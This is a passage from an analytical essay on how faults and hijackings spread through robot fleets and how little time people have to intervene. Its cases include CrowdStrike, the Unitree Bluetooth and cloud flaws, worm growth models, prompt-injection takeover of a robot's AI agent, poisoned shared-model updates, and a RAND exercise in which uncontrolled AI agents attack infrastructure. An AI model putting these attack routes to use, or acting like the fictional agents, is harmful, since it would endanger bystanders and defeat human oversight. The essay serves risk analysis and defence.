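A company won't know these probabilities precisely in an emergency, but it often knows what kind of fault has occurred. A lost connection alone doesn't mean a car is driving badly, so the car should normally have time to leave the road. If a faulty update is making cars hit pedestrians, or a hijacker is steering them, they should brake immediately, even in a fast lane. Driving them somewhere to park would mean relying on the same software that is causing the harm. An immediate stop also makes sense if serious harm has begun and the operator can't tell which cars are affected.

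The balance between the risks of stopping and of continuing depends on the type of machine. An operator can stop every carrier in a warehouse on weak evidence of a problem, but cutting the power to every drone over a city would be justified only if the crashes would do less harm than leaving the drones in flight.

If the danger allows it, a company can halt one district at a time and keep routes open for ambulances. It also needs enough people to clear the stopped cars. If 20 crews each take half an hour per car, they can remove 100 cars in two and a half hours and 1,000 cars in 25 hours.

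## How one fault or takeover reaches a whole fleet

How many robots people have to stop, and how soon, depends on how a fault or takeover reaches them. It can come through a software update, the cloud service that commands the fleet, a flaw that lets one robot infect another, or an AI model that all the robots share.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish two of the risks that a network adds to a group of humanoids, correlation and propagation. Correlation arises when several robots depend on the same communication or coordination process. For example, if the robots all transmit at the same moments, the information they share can go out of date for several of them at once. Propagation occurs when shared information carries an error or malicious behaviour from one robot to others. They apply correlation only to communication and coordination, but the same reasoning extends to any shared component,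 including software. When one fault in a shared component disables or misdirects many machines, it is called a common-cause failure.

Isolating the first infected robot can stop an attack that spreads from robot to robot, but not a common-cause failure, because the other robots already have the fault.

Common-cause failures are also easy to underestimate. As an invented example, suppose each of 10,000 robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 robots fail each day, and more than 30 practically never do. If instead all the robots fail because of the same trigger, which occurs on one day in 1,000, the average is still 10 failures a day, but all 10,000 fail together about once every three years. The company could go years without any failure to warn it of the risk.

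### Updates

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows computers running its protection software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected computers at about 8.5 million, an average of about 109,000 a minute. Each computer received the file from CrowdStrike's own service, not from another computer.

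CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty file was one of its quick updates against new threats, which skipped those stages. The program that checked these files had a bug and missed the fault. CrowdStrike had also relied on a stress test from March and on earlier files that had worked. A robot company could easily make the same mistake with a new map or a changed setting, which looks too minor for full testing but can reach every robot.

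Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet connected, but it didn't fix those that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers were online by 29 July, ten days after the crash. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The file affected fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but the disruption was wide because many large organisations used CrowdStrike.

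Electrek reports that Jeep's parent company, Stellantis, sent an update to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids on 10 October 2025. Some owners suddenly lost power while driving, and others had to have their cars towed. FCA US's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, explains that the update could disrupt communication between the car's network module and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor could then reset itself and cut the drive power.

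According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, drivers would get no warning. The manufacturer opened its investigation on 14 October, four days after the update. KTVU's *Chrysler recalls over 24,000 Jeeps due to possible loss of drive power* (2025) puts the recall at 24,238 cars, though not necessarily all of them lost power. The company knew of no accidents or injuries, according to The EV Report.

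CrowdStrike's file crashed computers as soon as they loaded it, so the company had strong evidence of a fault within minutes. A Jeep, however, could install its update without trouble and lose power on a later drive. A delayed fault like this does its harm more gradually, but the update can reach more machines before anyone sees a reason to withdraw it.

An attacker could hide harmful code in an update and set it to act weeks later. Installation would take time, since some robots are switched off or out of contact. But once every robot had the update, the harmful action could start across the fleet at the same second, so no one would see it spread. Releasing updates in stages helps only if the fault appears before the next stage.

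A robot can reject a tampered update if it properly checks where the update came from. Unitree's robots had a flaw in this check, according to the security-flaw database of NIST (2026), the American standards agency. An unauthorised person could alter the firmware, the basic software that runs the robot, and the robot would still accept it. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree offered as of 26 February 2026. At that time, nobody had published a way to insert an altered update without the owner's knowledge, so the flaw alone did not give an attacker control of a fleet.

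### Cloud accounts and services

An intruder who controls a fleet's cloud service doesn't need to install anything on the robots, because they already follow the service's commands. The time to reach the whole fleet depends on how fast the service sends commands. If it sent 1,000 a second, for example, 100,000 robots would each receive one within 100 seconds. Offline robots would miss the command, and others might reject it if their own software checked whether it was safe.

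Cloud flaws have exposed Tesla's cars, DJI's vacuums and Pudu's restaurant robots to outsiders, and humanoids can have the same weakness. In December 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao gave a talk on one such flaw at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. They say in their abstract that the flaw, in Unitree's cloud management, let them take over any G1 humanoid connected to the internet.

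This is the strongest claim about reach in the Unitree record, because the attacker would not need to be near the robot. But the abstract claims only that an attacker could take over any one robot, not that they could command all of them at once. An attacker targeting a fleet would also have to reach the robots in quick succession, before Unitree noticed and closed the flaw.

The company may be able to close a flaw in its servers quickly, because it can change them without waiting for each robot to download an update. But the fix has to cover every server, and DJI's first fix did not.

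### Spread from robot to robot

If one robot can infect another, each newly infected robot helps to infect more. The number first doubles at a steady pace and then levels off as the robots left to infect run out. A standard equation from the study of epidemics describes this growth:

I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−kt))

Here I(t) is the number of infected robots at time t, and N is the number that the flaw can affect. The constant e is about 2.718. The growth rate k is the number of robots that one infected robot infects per unit of time at the start, when almost every robot it contacts is still vulnerable, and k equals 0.693 divided by the initial doubling time. The equation starts with one infected robot at time zero and assumes infected robots contact others at random.

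The following times are illustrative and apply to a fleet of 100,000 robots. They count time in periods equal to the initial doubling time.

| Robots infected | Doubling periods | At 10 minutes each | At 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| 50% | 16.6 | 2.8 hours | 2.8 minutes |
| 90% | 19.8 | 3.3 hours | 3.3 minutes |

With a doubling time of 10 minutes, the attack takes about 100 minutes to reach the first 1,000 robots and only 66 more to reach the next 49,000. An operator who notices it at 1% of the fleet has about an hour before it reaches half, or about a minute if the doubling time is 10 seconds. A larger fleet gives little extra protection, because an attack on a million robots would reach the halfway point only 3.3 doubling periods later.

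Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have spread at both speeds. The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and infected at least 75,000 computers. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that pace, the equation predicts that 90% of 75,000 computers would be infected in about 2.7 minutes. Slammer took longer, passing 90% within 10 minutes, because its copies sent so much traffic that they clogged the networks.

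Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled only about every 37 minutes and infected more than 359,000 computers. The equation gives about 13 hours for it to reach 90%, close to the 14 hours the outbreak took.

Network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by human standards. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the filters did nothing to limit the worm's spread because it had already infected nearly every vulnerable computer. The paper concludes that defences against such worms have to be automatic. Slammer carried no destructive code, but it disrupted cash machines and an emergency call centre's data-entry terminals in Bellevue, Washington.

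Robots probably couldn't infect each other over Bluetooth as quickly as Slammer spread. Slammer fit in a single message and didn't wait for a reply, so one computer could attack thousands of others every second. A robot would first have to find another within radio range and connect to it.

### The evidence from Unitree's robots

In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models, the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum, they called it wormable, meaning an infected robot could find others within range and take them over without human help. The demonstration program they published only restarts a robot. They also warned of an army of infected robots, which they inferred from what the flaw allows.

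Using several models from the same maker may offer less protection than it appears to. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, states that all Unitree models run firmware derived from the same code. A Unitree humanoid and robot dog can therefore have the same flaw.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris warned that an attacker could disable a robot's ability to install new firmware, so a fix may not help a robot that is already infected.

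In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published two more flaws in the G1 that together gave him full control of a robot within Bluetooth range. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that an infected G1 could then attack other G1s nearby. The Bluetooth newsletter Novel Bits described an infection that could keep spreading from robot to robot indefinitely. Laflamme had tested the technique on two robots in the same room, so his test is evidence of at most one robot infecting another. An infection could plausibly spread further in a warehouse where dozens of G1s work close together, but nobody has shown how far or how fast it would travel.

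Even one hijacked robot could hurt someone. A G1 weighs about 40 kilograms, and Laflamme warned that an attacker could switch off its collision detection.

The repair each flaw needed depended on where it was. Unitree's cloud service didn't check whether a user owned the robot in question. Unitree fixed this in July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), which closed the route to other people's robots. The weaknesses on the robots themselves needed new firmware, and as of 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm that a corrected version existed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists the first of the two flaws as present in the G1 EDU's firmware up to version 1.5.2.

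### What slows an infection

Radio range can change the shape of the growth as well as its speed. Suppose that 100,000 robots stand in a square grid and that each infected robot can reach only its four nearest neighbours, all of which it infects within ten minutes. Robots in the middle of the infected area soon have no uninfected neighbours, so only those at the edge spread the attack. An infection starting at the centre would take about 26 hours to reach half the robots, compared with 2.8 hours under random contact. Real fleets also have walls and empty streets between groups of robots, but an infection could cross those gaps if someone moved an infected robot, for instance to a repair shop, or if the robots travelled around a city.

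Running different software on some of the robots slows an attack and limits how far it can spread. If half of the 100,000 robots are immune, half of the attack's random contacts fail, so the initial doubling time rises from 10 minutes to 20. The attack then takes 5.2 hours to infect half of the 50,000 vulnerable robots, and the 50,000 immune robots stay safe.

Switching a robot off protects it from infection only temporarily. Computers that were offline during the 78 minutes when CrowdStrike was distributing its faulty file escaped the crash because the company had withdrawn the file before they came back online. But a robot switched back on near an infected one is still vulnerable unless somebody has fixed the flaw in the meantime.

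Patches work well for robots that receive them in time, but owners are often slow to install them. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched about six months earlier. During the Code Red outbreak, owners took 16 days to fix the flaw on most affected computers, and thousands of computers still had it six weeks later.

Those figures come from *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study by Moore, Shannon and colleagues that simulated how quickly defenders have to contain a worm when patches come too late. They modelled a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable computers, and counted a defence as fully effective if it kept the infection to 1% of those computers after 24 hours.

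If defenders blocked each computer infected by the worm individually, they had to react within 20 minutes. An infected computer took about that long to find its next victim, so with a slower response the worm spread faster than they could block it. If they instead recognised the worm's code and blocked it everywhere, they had up to two hours, because the first detection protected every computer. A worm that probed for victims 100 times as fast cut those two hours to about two minutes.

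These limits assume that every computer takes part in the defence. In another simulation, the 100 largest internet providers blocked the worm's traffic on 99.7% of the paths between networks. However quickly they reacted, a worm that probed ten times as fast as Code Red still infected at least 18% of the vulnerable computers, because it could spread through the few open paths.

The same reasoning gives a rough deadline for isolating robots. If infections double every 10 minutes under random contact, each infected robot infects another after about 14 minutes on average. Staff can stop the spread by isolating robots individually only if they usually find and cut off each infected robot sooner than that. If infections doubled every 10 seconds, staff would have about 14 seconds.

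A company can do better by closing the route of infection on every robot at once. If the infection travels over Bluetooth, the company can order the whole fleet to switch Bluetooth off. Infected robots may ignore the order, but the spread still stops if the healthy ones obey. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners of Unitree robots to disable Bluetooth in advance and use only isolated Wi-Fi networks. These precautions make the robots less convenient to set up, but they don't depend on anyone noticing an attack.

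Averages can also make a defence look safer than it is. After four hours, the simulated worm had infected 55% of the vulnerable computers on average, but in the worst 5% of simulations it had infected more than 80%. In those simulations, a few chance infections at the start gave the worm a lead that kept growing. A company that plans for the average outbreak will sometimes respond too late.

### One AI model in every robot

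Robots that share an AI model all have its errors from the day they install it, so an error doesn't have to spread between them. The harm appears as fast as the robots meet the situation that triggers the error. Waymo's closed-lane flaw surfaced slowly because few cars met the arrangement of cones that triggered it. A snowstorm or a power cut could trigger an error in every robot in a city within minutes. Robots that work in different places and do different tasks are less likely to fail together.

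People can also create the trigger on purpose. Qu, Xu and Xiao report that they gained full control of a Unitree robot through its AI agent by prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into material the AI reads. If many robots use the same agent, the same instructions may work on all of them, though Qu, Xu and Xiao don't mention a fleet test in their abstract. An attack can also spread between robots that instruct each other through language models. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which one compromised robot in such a team spread unsafe actions to the others through its messages.

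Shared learning also connects the robots. Many fleets could improve faster by pooling their experience, training one model on it and sending the result back to every robot. Nguyen and colleagues describe a system called LWD that sends a full model to each robot after every update. A harmful lesson in the shared model would then reach the fleet with the next update. With nightly updates, as in their factory example, that could happen overnight.

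An accidental error in one robot's data would often make little difference among data from thousands of others. A poisoned update, which an attacker designs to corrupt the shared model, is harder to dilute. FedREDefense helps to identify poisoned updates by testing whether they could have come from a robot's real local data. Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to verify shared knowledge before the whole fleet receives it. But none of the studies of humanoid collaboration that they compared examined how an unsafe update could spread, so the speed and reach of such a failure remain unknown.

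Differences between robots' bodies offer some protection, because a skill learned on one body often doesn't work on another without adjustment. This protection will presumably weaken as developers get better at transferring skills, since the same methods could also transfer mistakes.

A shared model also makes it harder for robots to check each other. If one car misreads a closed lane as open, a second car with the same model will probably misread it too, so their agreement is poor evidence that the lane is open. A useful check has to come from a source that tends to make different mistakes, such as a separately developed model, another kind of sensor or a person at the roadside.

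## Why the time left to intervene can fall to zero

When a fault or takeover has reached a whole fleet, people have the least time to respond if all the robots act on it at once. The argument that human reactions would then come too late has four premises:

1. Many robots share a point of control, such as a cloud service, a password or an AI model.
2. A person, a fault or an AI system can make those robots act together.
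3. Each robot can seriously harm somebody within seconds.
4. People need minutes to stop a fleet.

If all four conditions are true of a fleet, nobody can prevent the first round of harm by reacting to it, and a larger fleet will do more harm in that round. But software on the robots might still block a harmful movement, and people could still prevent later harm.

### How much of the argument is established

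In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution that evidence for one step of a disaster doesn't establish the steps that follow. The same caution applies to robot fleets. Researchers have demonstrated shared control several times, but no one appears to have shown a hijacked fleet harming people on command.

Yarbo's robot lawnmowers are a clear case of dangerous machines that one intruder could control together. Each weighs about 90 kilograms and has rotating blades. According to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*, every mower had the same administrator password, so anyone who broke into one could get into the rest. If an owner changed the password, the next software update changed it back. Origo's *Tízezernél is több fűnyírót irányíthatnak távolról a hackerek* (2026) puts the number of exposed mowers at about 11,000.

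Andreas Makris, one of the researchers who disclosed Unitree's Bluetooth flaw, discovered this. He was in Germany, roughly 10,000 kilometres away, when he steered a mower towards Sean Hollister, a reporter for The Verge, who was lying on the ground. The mower was climbing onto Hollister's chest when Makris stopped it. Origo reports that the emergency stop button would have offered little protection because Makris could restart the mower immediately. Only cutting its internet connection would have shut him out. The shared password makes it plausible that he could have driven thousands of mowers at once, though steering one doesn't prove it.

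Companies regularly make robots act together, for instance in drone shows. Robots can also act alike without coordination. Three of the Waymo cars with the closed-lane flaw drove into the same construction zone in November 2026, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. It is still an assumption that an attacker or an AI system could prepare a harmful simultaneous action without anyone noticing.

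The person with legitimate control of a fleet could also misuse it. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), the launch paper of the Physical AI Safety Institute, a research nonprofit, warns that whoever controls many capable robots would have great power and could be very hard to remove. A fast stop command would not help if the people able to send it were giving the harmful orders.

Whether a robot can do serious harm within seconds depends on its weight, speed and tools. A car, a large drone or a mower can, but a robot vacuum would struggle to. Crude harm takes little skill. A car can hit a pedestrian, and a 40-kilogram humanoid can injure someone by falling on them. Limited dexterity is a good reason, at present, to doubt that humanoids could do harm that takes more skill. The Physical AI Safety Institute reports that AI models for general-purpose robots typically succeed at 80% to 90%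 of tasks in controlled tests. It concludes that an AI system trying to get something done in the physical world could currently persuade a person more easily than it could control a robot. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* doesn't think humanoids are anywhere close to being able to replace people.

The claim that people need minutes to intervene is well supported for decisions about a whole fleet. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, Waymo paused its service 14 minutes after the mayor's text about the blocked fire engine. The claim is weaker for a small, closely supervised fleet, where an operator who is already watching the right robot may need only seconds.

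### Fast harm and lost warnings

Even a single robot can cause harm too quickly for a person to prevent. Suppose a robot takes two seconds to swing round and strike a bystander. The intervention time is two seconds rather than zero, but people typically need about three seconds just to react, so the margin is negative and an operator already watching the robot would be too late.

A large fleet adds a different problem if all its robots act at once, because no accident happens early enough to help people prevent the others. For example, 1,000 robots might have a fault that will make each of them strike one person. If one robot fails each day, the company has only two seconds to intervene before the first person is hit, but it then has more than five weeks to investigate and halt the other robots before the fortieth would be. If all 1,000 robots strike at the same moment, the company has two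 seconds to protect everyone.

Robotaxi companies have benefited from such warnings. After a single Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in May 2026, the company paused its service there and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes how regulators took the whole fleet of General Motors' subsidiary Cruise off the road by revoking its permit after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

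A warning gives a company time to fix a problem but doesn't guarantee that it will. After Waymo updated its software to deal with flooding, another of its cars drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, the company paused its San Francisco service because cars were getting stuck in the rain. California's regulator told Kelety that similar incidents in construction zones had occurred on 18 May, almost six months before the state barred the cars from its freeways.

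A drone show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 had no comparable warning period. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes how nearly 500 drones took off together without the file containing their final flight paths, although the control system had just shown them all as ready. They rose unevenly, and as they moved into position for the first picture, some collided and fell. One hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The show lost about 48 drones, roughly one in ten.

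The pilot could have paused the show after the collisions, but pausing took several steps and the drones still had to return to the ground along their planned paths, so he judged it safest to let the show continue. The remaining drones finished and landed without further trouble. The pilot was present and watching but had no good stop command to give.

### How harm grows with the fleet

A simple formula estimates how much harm a fleet does before people stop it:

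harm before the stop = N × r × T

The number of harmful acts committed before people stop the robots is N × r × T, where N is the number of robots acting, r is the number of harmful acts per robot per minute, and T is the response time in minutes. Suppose each robot commits one harmful act every five minutes, so r is 0.2, and people need ten minutes to stop them. Ten robots would commit 20 harmful acts in that time, and 100,000 robots would commit 200,000. With the same response time, each minute of delay allows 10,000 times as many harmful acts in the larger fleet.

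The formula assumes that all the robots start together. A gradual start would give operators a warning before most of the fleet joined in. If ten robots joined each minute, an average of 50 would be active during the ten minutes before the stop, and they would commit about 100 acts. The whole fleet would commit 200,000 in the same time if it started at once.

The number of acts falls in proportion to the response time. Cutting the response time from ten minutes to one reduces the 200,000 acts to 20,000, but if the company then made its fleet ten times larger, the total would return to 200,000. The stop command also has to reach every robot. If it misses 0.1% of the 100,000 robots, those 100 will commit another 1,200 acts in the following hour.

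One harmful act every five minutes is probably too high a rate for most real fleets, because many robots have nobody within reach at a given moment. For example, a delivery robot on an empty pavement at night can't hit anyone. The rate r has to be an average that includes such robots. A harmful act may also cause a bruise rather than a death.

Some machines can do serious harm only once. A small drone that dives into a crowd will probably break, and a car that crashes at high speed usually can't drive on. If an attacker made 100,000 cars crash within five seconds, cutting the response time from ten minutes to one would prevent none of the crashes, although it might help ambulances get through. Only measures in place before the attack could have reduced the number of crashes.

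Batteries limit how long a robot can keep going. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and some waited so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Batteries usually take hours to run down, so they wouldn't limit a ten-minute attack, but they would limit one that nobody could stop. If each battery lasted four hours, the 100,000 robots in the example would commit 4.8 million acts before running out of power. The company could limit the harm to those four hours by cutting the power to the robots' chargers, provided the attacker didn't control the chargers too.

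A mixed fleet offers better protection. If only one robot in five has the flaw, N falls from 100,000 to 20,000 and the number of acts falls from 200,000 to 40,000. Owners of the other robots also have time to disconnect them after hearing about the attack, which they wouldn't have if every robot acted at once. This protection depends on real differences in software, which a mix of Unitree models wouldn't provide.

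### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

Simultaneous harm doesn't require an attacker. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow called a technology interactively complex if its parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee. A system is tightly coupled if it has little slack in time or capacity for detecting an error and responding to it. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, however good the safety devices are.

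Many connected fleets fit this description. Their slack in time is the margin, and their slack in capacity includes operators who are free to help. A company that adds cars without adding operators reduces its slack, although its service may work just as well on an ordinary day.

The Orlando accident involved several small errors. The show lacked the flight-path file and was also rotated by 7 degrees. The rotation put the boundary the drones were not supposed to cross too close to the audience. The crew had also set that boundary at 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre. According to the NTSB, these errors together left less safe space than company standards required.

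Perrow's word "inevitable" seems too strong for this accident, because someone could have checked that every drone had the file. The operator, Sky Elements, has since proposed that a senior pilot confirm all the necessary steps before each show and that crews get more time to prepare. Perrow's argument is more convincing for a fleet whose robots learn, share data and work among people, since no checklist can cover every way these activities might interact.

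Jackson concludes that people should expect AI accidents to become a normal part of life. The scenarios he cites would cost from millions to billions of dollars, but even the largest would fall well short of a national catastrophe. If he is right, a typical fleet accident will look more like the incidents in Orlando or Wuhan than a mass hijacking of robots.

### When the harm takes hours

People have much more time to intervene if a robot has to work for hours before it can hurt anyone. Suppose a harmful task needs three hours of uninterrupted work, and people can stop the fleet within ten minutes of seeing the work begin. Then no robot will finish the task, whether the fleet has ten robots or 100,000.

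This protection depends on someone recognising the preparations. If hijacked delivery robots spend three hours carrying dangerous parcels along their usual routes, they appear to be making normal deliveries. If they do nothing suspicious until the last five minutes, people have only those five minutes to respond. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people's trust in one robot may extend to the rest of its fleet, so a long record of harmless deliveries could make bystanders even less suspicious.

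Long tasks also give robots more opportunities to fail. If a task has 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it will complete the whole task only about 12% of the time. At 80% per step, the figure is about 1%. An attacker with 100,000 robots could compensate by having all of them try, and at the higher rate about 12,000 would succeed. But the other 88,000 would fail somewhere along the way, and that would be hard to miss. (These are illustrative figures, because robots that share an AI model would often fail at the same step.)

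In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, another RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) describe a possible future in which robots are much more capable and millions of them are "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The scenario assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They acknowledge that experts disagree on when AGI might arrive. They worry most about robots that can move around easily, use their hands skilfully and run such an AI on their onboard computers.

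The scenarios range from one criminal stalking somebody with a hijacked robot to an attack on a whole country by a state or an AI system with harmful goals. The most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to some of the hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks nearby. Other vehicles block the highways so that emergency services can't get through, and driverless locomotives block the railway lines. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the container shipping in the United States.

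In an attack like this, vehicles could block a highway within minutes, but someone would first have to obtain the explosives and load them, which would give the police a chance to intervene. Different companies usually make the drones, road vehicles and locomotives that the attack requires, so a single shared flaw would probably not be enough. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that AGI could make it easier to hack many kinds of machine at once. That is possible, but the scenario then depends on a capability that nobody has yet demonstrated on such a scale.

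Despite these scenarios, Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They think existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly. They also prefer specialised robots to general-purpose ones, because a hacked Roomba vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

That comparison works well for harm that requires hands or several skills, but poorly for harm that takes two seconds. Yarbo's mower and a robotaxi are specialised machines, and either can kill a person faster than most humanoids could. A regulator concerned with intervention time would therefore look at a machine's weight, speed and tools as well as how many tasks it can do.

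### The lack of a recorded attack

There appears to be no public record of anyone using a hijacked civilian robot fleet for a coordinated physical attack. Most news about robot security concerns flaws that researchers found before criminals used them. Modern Robotics' round-up *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (December 2026) covers robot vacuums that could control each other, a robot dog open to hijacking and Unitree's G1. It describes the practical risk as small for most British households.

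Anyone who looked could have found flaws in several large fleets, yet nobody seems to have used them to hurt people on a large scale. This is evidence against the most alarming claims. Criminals may see little profit in such attacks, and most of the exposed machines were too small or too slow to do much damage.

A record without attacks is weaker evidence about the future. Even if the chance of an attack were 26% every year, ten years would pass without one about one time in 20. Ten quiet years therefore can't rule out a chance that high, though the actual chance may be far lower. The fleets are also changing, and ten years of experience with robot vacuums is little evidence of the risk from 100,000 driverless cars.

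### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that RAND based on a fictional attack because there was no real one to study. The runs took place over two months from spring 2025. In each, 11 to 14 people played members of a White House committee that advises the president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the last run was a current or former official.

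In the exercise's scenario, a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries had reported similar attacks. At first, the participants didn't know who was responsible. In the second half, set one week later, they learned that AI agents acting without human control had carried out the attack. By then the agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, but nobody knew what their goals were.

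Participants in all four runs wanted to shut down the affected machines but questioned whether the government could do it. They discussed a nationwide shutdown, a narrower one for the riskiest machines, isolating data centres the attacker might have reached, and taking vital infrastructure offline. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines in advance, while others raised concerns about security and civil rights. Once participants knew AI agents were responsible, their ideas for fighting back went as far as using electromagnetic pulse weapons to destroy electronics.

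Some participants thought the public might need to help by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that people might smash equipment the country needed for its recovery. The groups that discussed this did not agree.

Participants couldn't choose an overall response without knowing who the attacker was. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, but an attack by uncontrolled AI agents called for quick cooperation with China. They also didn't know which machines were in use, which were most vulnerable, or how much a shutdown would harm the public. They would have needed help from the machines' makers and operators, some of them abroad. One group pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the communication networks needed to coordinate any response.

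When participants were unsure whether another attack was coming, they leaned towards more aggressive action to prevent one, even if it caused disruption.

Sienicki and Sienicki list four things a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively: usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. An operator facing a two-second attack may have all of these except time. The participants in RAND's exercise had a fictional week but lacked evidence about the attacker and a practical means of shutting down the machines, and a longer intervention time would not have solved either problem.

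RAND scripted the attack, so the exercise shows how people deliberate in a crisis, not how likely such a crisis is. It also doesn't measure response time, because the week between its two halves was scripted too. In the scenario, 26 people had died before the participants first met, so the participants could not have prevented those deaths. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants might be able to identify the attacker quickly, which could show how much a delay in doing so matters.

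Participants found some measures that made sense regardless of who was responsible, including plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A company doesn't need to know who hijacked its cars before stopping them, even though a government may need days to decide how to respond to China.

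## Limits that act before anyone reacts

If a fleet can do serious harm before people react, its operator has to limit the harm in advance. Limiting the robots' speed gives people more time to intervene. Other limits automatically block a dangerous movement or keep a bad command from reaching most of the fleet.

### Caps on speed, force and working area

A lower top speed lengthens the intervention time and makes a collision less severe. Suppose a delivery robot is heading for a person 10 metres away, and its operator needs 8 seconds to stop it. At 2 metres per second, the robot reaches the person after 5 seconds, 3 seconds before the operator can stop it. At 0.5 metres per second, it would take 20 seconds, which leaves the operator 12 seconds to spare. If the robot still hits the person, it has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it would have had at the higher speed. However, every trip takes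 four times as long.

Vermeer and colleagues suggest speed caps for household and gardening robots. For robots that care for elderly people, they suggest limiting the range of motion and grip strength, so that the robot can't pinch somebody while lifting them. But a robot that lifts adults still needs strong motors, so it could hurt someone even with a weaker grip.

A hijacker may be able to raise a cap that exists only in the robot's ordinary software. A small motor is a more dependable limit because nobody can enlarge it over the network.

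Operators of real fleets already limit where their machines can go, but Waymo's first restrictions didn't keep its cars out of closed lanes, and the boundary for the Orlando drone show was in the wrong place.

### A second controller on the robot

A fixed speed cap slows a robot in an empty corridor as much as in a crowd. The Simplex architecture is more flexible. It lets a capable but unproven program control the robot for as long as a simpler, more reliable program could still make the robot safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the parts and how they interact:

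1. The main controller, often a neural network, works out the next movement.
2. A monitor checks whether that movement could lead to danger.
3. If it couldn't, the movement goes ahead.
4. If it could, the monitor switches to the safe controller, which stops or steadies the robot.
5. Once the robot is safe and stable, the monitor can switch back.

Engineers use the term "runtime assurance" for this kind of checking during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains why it suits robots that learn. Engineers cannot test such a robot in every situation it will meet, and they cannot yet fully verify a realistic learning system, but they can restrict that system's authority over the robot.

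The monitor has to switch before the robot reaches the limit of safety, because sensing, computing and moving all take time. Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, set the switching point for a four-legged robot at a fraction η of that limit:

the robot is safe while: deviation ≤ c

the safe controller takes over when: deviation > η × c, with η between 0 and 1

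The deviation is the difference between the robot's actual and planned motion, and c is the largest safe deviation. For example, if c is a tilt of 20 degrees and η is 0.7, the safe controller takes over at 14 degrees. A robot tipping at 60 degrees per second would have a tenth of a second left before reaching the limit.

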